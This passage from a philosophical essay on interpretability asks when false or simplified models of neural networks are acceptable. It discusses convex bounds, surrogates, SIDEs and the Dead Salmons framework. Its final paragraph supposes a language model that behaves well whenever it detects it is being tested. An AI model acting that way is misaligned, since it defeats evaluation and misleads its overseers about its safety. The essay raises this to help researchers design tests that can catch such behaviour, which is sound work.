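An instrumentalist may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two seem to describe different underlying things but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever makes the problem easier. In van Fraassen's terms, she can accept both formulations without believing either account of what lies underneath.

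Someone who only wants to predict XOR for inputs of 0 and 1 can use either explanation. But the two networks at the start of this section give different outputs for some other inputs. If A and B are both ½, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. An engineer who had tested only 0s and 1s could mistake one network for the other, and would then be badly wrong about this input. If her network might receive such inputs, she has to find out which one she has.

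Rival explanations also predict different results when someone edits the network. Suppose an output of 1 is harmful in the network with two copies of X, and the engineer wants to prevent it. She finds the circuit through P, which predicts the output perfectly, and concludes that disabling P will keep the output at 0. When she disables it, the network behaves exactly as before, because Q still carries the signal. She could safely use the circuit to predict the output, but she needed to test what happens without P before relying on the circuit to change the network.

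## When a false model helps and when it hides a flaw

A circuit can predict a network's output perfectly and still mislead an engineer who wants to change that output. Whether a false model is good enough depends on what people do with it and on how they tested it. The seven kinds of model discussed so far differ a lot in both respects:

| Case | False assumption | What it predicts | How researchers tested it | Where it fails | Can anyone say why it works? |
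|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex bounds | The loss is a bowl | Loss curves and good learning rates | New training runs | Some schedule rankings, when the weights grow | Partly: the path of training may be convex-like |
| Linear networks | No nonlinear functions, or weights that barely move | What a network learns first, and how fast | Exact solutions against trained networks | When nonlinearity or new features matter | Yes for tiny weight changes, loosely otherwise |
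| Toy superposition | Features are independent directions | More features than neurons, and how loss falls with width | Tiny networks, then language models | How related features are arranged | Yes in the toy, less surely in language models |
| Replacement models | A layer's work consists of sparse features | What happens if someone swaps a feature | Interventions on the original network | Effects many layers later, and anything in the error terms | Partly: some intermediate steps look real |
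| Simplified attention | A few directions are enough | Which bracket comes next | New structures and greater depths | Most new structures | Yes, but only in hindsight |
| Surrogates | The decision rule is a line or a short list | Decisions, often near one case | Altered inputs and user studies | Distant cases and correlated inputs | Sometimes: many curves are nearly straight close up |
| Matching an algorithm | The network runs one simple algorithm | Outputs after swapping activations | Interchange interventions | Rival algorithms fit as well | Often not: a flexible map can do the work itself |

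The last two columns are related because explaining why a model works makes it easier to predict where it will fail. Theorists can explain why linearized networks work, but engineers have only a partial explanation for the convex bound.

The convex bound is still the clearest success in the table, because it improved new training runs. The clearest failure is the four-dimensional projection of a network's attention, which was reliable only on familiar bracket structures. Any general method for judging false models should distinguish between these two cases.

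### Sullivan's test for harmless distortions

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the ideal gas law with a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, built in 2021 by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This assumption was dropped because it put too much of the blame on farms. Physicists have kept the gas law, although it falsely assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another.

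Suppose a road and a farm each release 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and half of each lands more than 5 kilometres away. They are equally responsible, but a model that ignores the road's nitrogen beyond 5 kilometres counts 50 tonnes from the road and 100 from the farm, so it attributes two thirds of the nitrogen to the farm. The 5-kilometre limit makes the model badly misleading for comparing the two sources, though it would be fine for predicting how much nitrogen the road leaves on the field beside it. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, but physicists can show that these forces hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature.

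SIDEs stands for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'". Sullivan wants anyone who explains a network with a simplified model to start with the purpose of the explanation. They should then say which scientific practice justifies this kind of distortion, what that practice's ideals are, and which rules turn those ideals into tests. Finally, they should check that users understand the result correctly. The idealization succeeds only if it passes at every stage and the stages fit together.

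As a working example she takes Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference. She suggests three rules for testing this. If b is the network and e is the simplified model, they are roughly:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant |
| Prob | The chosen rule holds with a probability above some threshold t |

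These rules give different results for the simplified model of the skin-lesion classifier. The model matches the network on 98% of photographs, so it fails the map rule but passes a probabilistic version with a threshold of 95%. It fails elimination because it treats the ruler as irrelevant, and cropping out the ruler would presumably change the network's answer in the 20 disputed photographs. Sullivan thinks an explanation may have to satisfy both the map rule and elimination.

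She finds that LIME and SHAP mostly fail to meet these standards. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the system, and LIME often did worse. She doesn't know of any experiment that tests elimination. One reason may be the amount of computation required, since 20 features that a model treats as irrelevant form about a million different sets. It is also unclear what it means to remove someone's age from a loan application.

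Starting with the purpose catches a different kind of mistake. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed $2,000 less. This can be true even if her race affected the decision most. Sullivan allows the bank to leave out her race if it is giving advice, as long as it doesn't present the advice as the reason for the refusal. But good advice also has to be right about the world. If the applicant has to repay the debt from her savings, and the system also counts savings, she may follow the advice and be refused again.

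The convex bound does fairly well on these rules. Its purpose is clear, and Schaipp and colleagues in effect tested whether the sudden drop in loss requires a neural network by reproducing it without one. But a user still has to consider whether the gradients shrink and, when ranking schedules, whether the weights grow.

The attention projection nearly passes when tested on familiar structures but fails on new ones, where the dimensions it leaves out matter. The map and elimination rules correctly require a model to work on every input, but they don't help anyone find the inputs where it fails. The elimination rule also misses backup signals. In the network with two copies of the same signal, P and Q, an explanation that mentions only P passes because removing Q changes nothing.

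If one simplified model fails, Sullivan suggests using several, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. She cites an attack designed to fool LIME that didn't fool SHAP. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the models conflict, and she admits that ordinary users may only get more confused. She also warns against rescuing a failed model by announcing a new kind of idealization that permits its errors.

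### Declaring the questions first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes well beyond testing explanations on untrained networks. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a network, and asks researchers to declare three things:

- μ, a distribution of queries, such as "what would the output be if this activation were 0?"
- E, the class of explanations they are willing to consider
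- D, a measure of how wrong an answer is

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

over queries q drawn from μ. If even the best explanation in E has a high error, the whole class is inadequate. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them instead of picking one.

Many existing scores have this form, although researchers rarely say so. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L if every interchange intervention is equally likely and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

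Suppose E contains two explanations of the network that outputs the sign of a + 4b, one that uses both numbers and one that uses only a. If all the queries come from the old data, both explanations have an error of 0, so they tie. If a share s of the queries comes from the new data, where b is larger, the correct explanation still has an error of 0 but the simpler one has an error of s/2, so the task has a unique answer. But if s is one in a thousand, a test with 1,000 random queries has a 61% chance of finding no disagreement, so the researcher needs to ask enough queries as well as declare the right ones.

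The framework separates four kinds of failure. A result may be due to chance, for example because the sample is small. The whole class of explanations may fit badly. Several explanations may fit equally well. Or the researcher may have measured something other than what she claims. The attention projection is mainly an example of this last failure. If μ contains only familiar bracket structures, the projection has almost no error. A researcher can correctly report this, but she would be wrong to claim that the projection shows how the network matches brackets.

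The convex bound has a different weakness. Schaipp and colleagues call the predicted and measured loss curves "strikingly similar", but that phrase doesn't specify a measure of similarity. Their tests on new runs fit the framework better because they have a natural measure of error, the extra loss from using the learning rate the theory recommends instead of the best one. The choice of E matters more, because formulas that don't assume convexity also predict loss curves well. If E includes those formulas, the curves are not evidence for convexity in particular.

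The framework can't determine which μ to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a researcher can still pick a task on which her favourite explanation does best, and asks only that she report the choice. Reporting it is an improvement, because readers can then object to it. The framework also isn't meant for exploratory research, studies of what users understand, or systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The last exclusion is a problem for language models, because their inputs change whenever their users do, so any μ for them is partly a guess about future inputs.

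### A surrogate that people keep up to date

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) uses van Fraassen's account of science as instructions for explaining networks. Its "theory" of a network has five parts: a growing record of what the network did, a class of simple models, procedures for building and revising a model, a current model that must agree with every observation in the record, and documentation that lets outsiders check it. Anyone who accepts the theory also commits to revising it whenever a new observation contradicts it.

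The example is a small network that uses seven measurements to sort abalone, a shellfish, into three classes by age. For each abalone, LIME picks up to three measurements that mattered most to the network's decision. The algorithm then checks whether the abalone falls inside one of the surrogate's boxes. Each box has a class and a range for each chosen measurement. If the abalone lies outside every box, the algorithm stretches one or adds a new one. If it lies in a box with the wrong class, the algorithm breaks up the box and redistributes its contents. If two abalone match on the chosen measurements but the network gives them different classes, the algorithm allows one more measurement per box and rebuilds the surrogate from the beginning.

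After processing 4,177 abalone and making 187 updates, the surrogate had 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of measurements. This is impressively compact, since a useless list with one tiny box per abalone would also agree with the whole record. But at least 12 of the 16 sets have only one box. For those sets, LIME's choice of measurements alone determines the surrogate's class, so much of the surrogate's success seems to come from LIME. LIME also has to run the network on 5,000 altered copies of each abalone, so the surrogate summarizes past decisions well but can't predict a new one without running the network first.

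The requirement is also weaker than van Fraassen's empirical adequacy, because Müller and colleagues require agreement only with the record and say they guarantee nothing beyond it. If nobody has recorded a photograph with a ruler in it, their method won't reveal the fault in the skin-lesion classifier. They also note that several surrogates can match a network perfectly while using different logic. Their remedy is to record more than the network's decisions, as they did with LIME's results.

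The convex bound would fail their requirement immediately, because its predicted losses are never exactly right. A standard that rejects one of the most useful models in the table is too strict for noisy measurements. An engineer could instead record a coarser result, such as which of two schedules gives the lower loss. She would then have to revise the bound because of the runs where the ranking of WSD and cosine reverses, and the later bound based on angles is the kind of revision she would need.

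Their method would work better on the attention projection. The first long sequence on which the projection disagreed with the network would trigger an update, so the mismatch would be noticed soon after people began using the network on such sequences. But the maintainer would learn about each failure only after it had happened, which matters little for brackets but might matter in a hospital. The method also assumes that the network stays fixed. If its owner retrains it, most of the record is out of date and the maintainer has to build a new theory.

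### Five ways to miss a flaw

An instrumentalist can use any of these frameworks without believing the model is true. But if she applies them badly or skips them, she can overlook a flaw in the model or the network.

A researcher may test a simplified model only on the kind of inputs she used to fit it. Testing it on other kinds of inputs is the obvious check. Dan Friedman and colleagues could do this easily because a program can generate 20,000 deeply nested bracket sequences. New photographs from other hospitals are much harder to get. Even a simplified model that needs no data to build, such as one-hot attention, should be tested this way.

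A second danger is to test a model only on its predictions and then use it to plan interventions. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe uses the activations in one layer to predict when a language model will refuse harmful requests. Changing those activations may still have no effect on refusals, because something in an earlier layer may cause both. They cite a study in which a probe was accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction it used didn't reliably change the network's behaviour. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations and measuring the effect. Testing 1,000 features one at a time on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs. Finding pairs of features that back each other up requires testing every pair, which takes about 50 million runs.

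People may also rely on a claim but say "it's only a model" when somebody questions it, as the users of Pfleiderer's chameleons do. To prevent this, they can list the decisions that depend on the model and repeat the analysis for each one without the doubtful assumption. With the nitrogen model, this would have meant letting the nitrogen from roads travel further and checking whether farms still got most of the blame. This requires the computation that the assumption was meant to avoid, though a trial on one small region might be enough. Researchers can also write down beforehand what result would make them withdraw a claim. This takes almost no effort, but it may make the claim sound less exciting.

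Sometimes nobody looks for a rival model that fits equally well. Suppose an autoencoder represents a recording with one number s for speech and another m for music. Another autoencoder could use s + m and s − m instead and reconstruct the recording just as well, because its decoder can recover s and m from them. A sparsity penalty helps if speech and music usually occur separately, since the second autoencoder then needs two active numbers where the first needs one. If they usually occur together, the mixture may incur a smaller penalty. A researcher can check for this problem with recordings in which only speech or only music varies, but these may be hard to get. In general, a researcher can search for rivals exhaustively only in tiny networks. Repeating the analysis with different data and random starting points is easier and will reveal some rivals but not all.

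Finally, the measure of success may miss rare but important behaviour. An average error of 2% is good enough for most purposes, but not if all the errors concern photographs with rulers. Reporting the error separately for each important group would reveal this, and is easy if the groups are known and the test set contains enough of each. Otherwise, it can require much more data. Being 95% confident that a model is wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 cases of some kind requires testing about 3,000 such cases without finding an error. If only one input in 1,000 is of that kind, this means collecting about three million ordinary inputs.

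### Who chooses the tests?

An instrumentalist can reply that these are all failures of testing. Milton Friedman asked for accurate predictions about the phenomena that matter, and a model tested only on familiar brackets hasn't been shown to predict unfamiliar ones. The result of an intervention is also observable, so van Fraassen's empirical adequacy already covers it. Believing the model wouldn't have helped either, because someone who believed the network used only four dimensions would have been even more confident about new structures than someone who merely accepted the projection.

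The instrumentalist can also point to successes that didn't require a true theory. Joshi and colleagues mention that concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. The grandmasters didn't need to know whether these were the only correct concepts, because they could see they were playing better.

A realist will answer that "test it properly" gives little guidance, because there are endlessly many inputs and interventions, and we can't tell which ones to try without knowing the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument against judging interpretability purely by results on practical tasks. Success on a stand-in task supports a conclusion about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would work for the stand-in but fail for the real task. People therefore need to ask why a method works and when it will stop working before they use a network where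 mistakes are dangerous. Joshi and colleagues claim only that this requires enough evidence to exclude the alternatives that matter for the task, not that it requires the one true description of the network.

The realist is right that a mechanism is an excellent guide. An engineer who knows that weight growth makes the convex bound unreliable can measure the weights before using the bound. But a mechanism isn't the only guide. A dermatologist who knows nothing about the network could suspect the rulers by looking through the photographs. Dan Friedman and colleagues could have found many of the errors on new bracket structures with an ordinary random sample. A researcher can also use a guess about the mechanism to choose a test without believing the guess, as van Fraassen's idea of acceptance allows.

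The realist's case is much stronger when the network can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Suppose a language model behaves well whenever its activations indicate that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind will then make it look safer, however carefully a researcher counts the errors. To find the fault, she has to build tests that the network can't distinguish from ordinary use, or find and disable the part of the network that distinguishes them.
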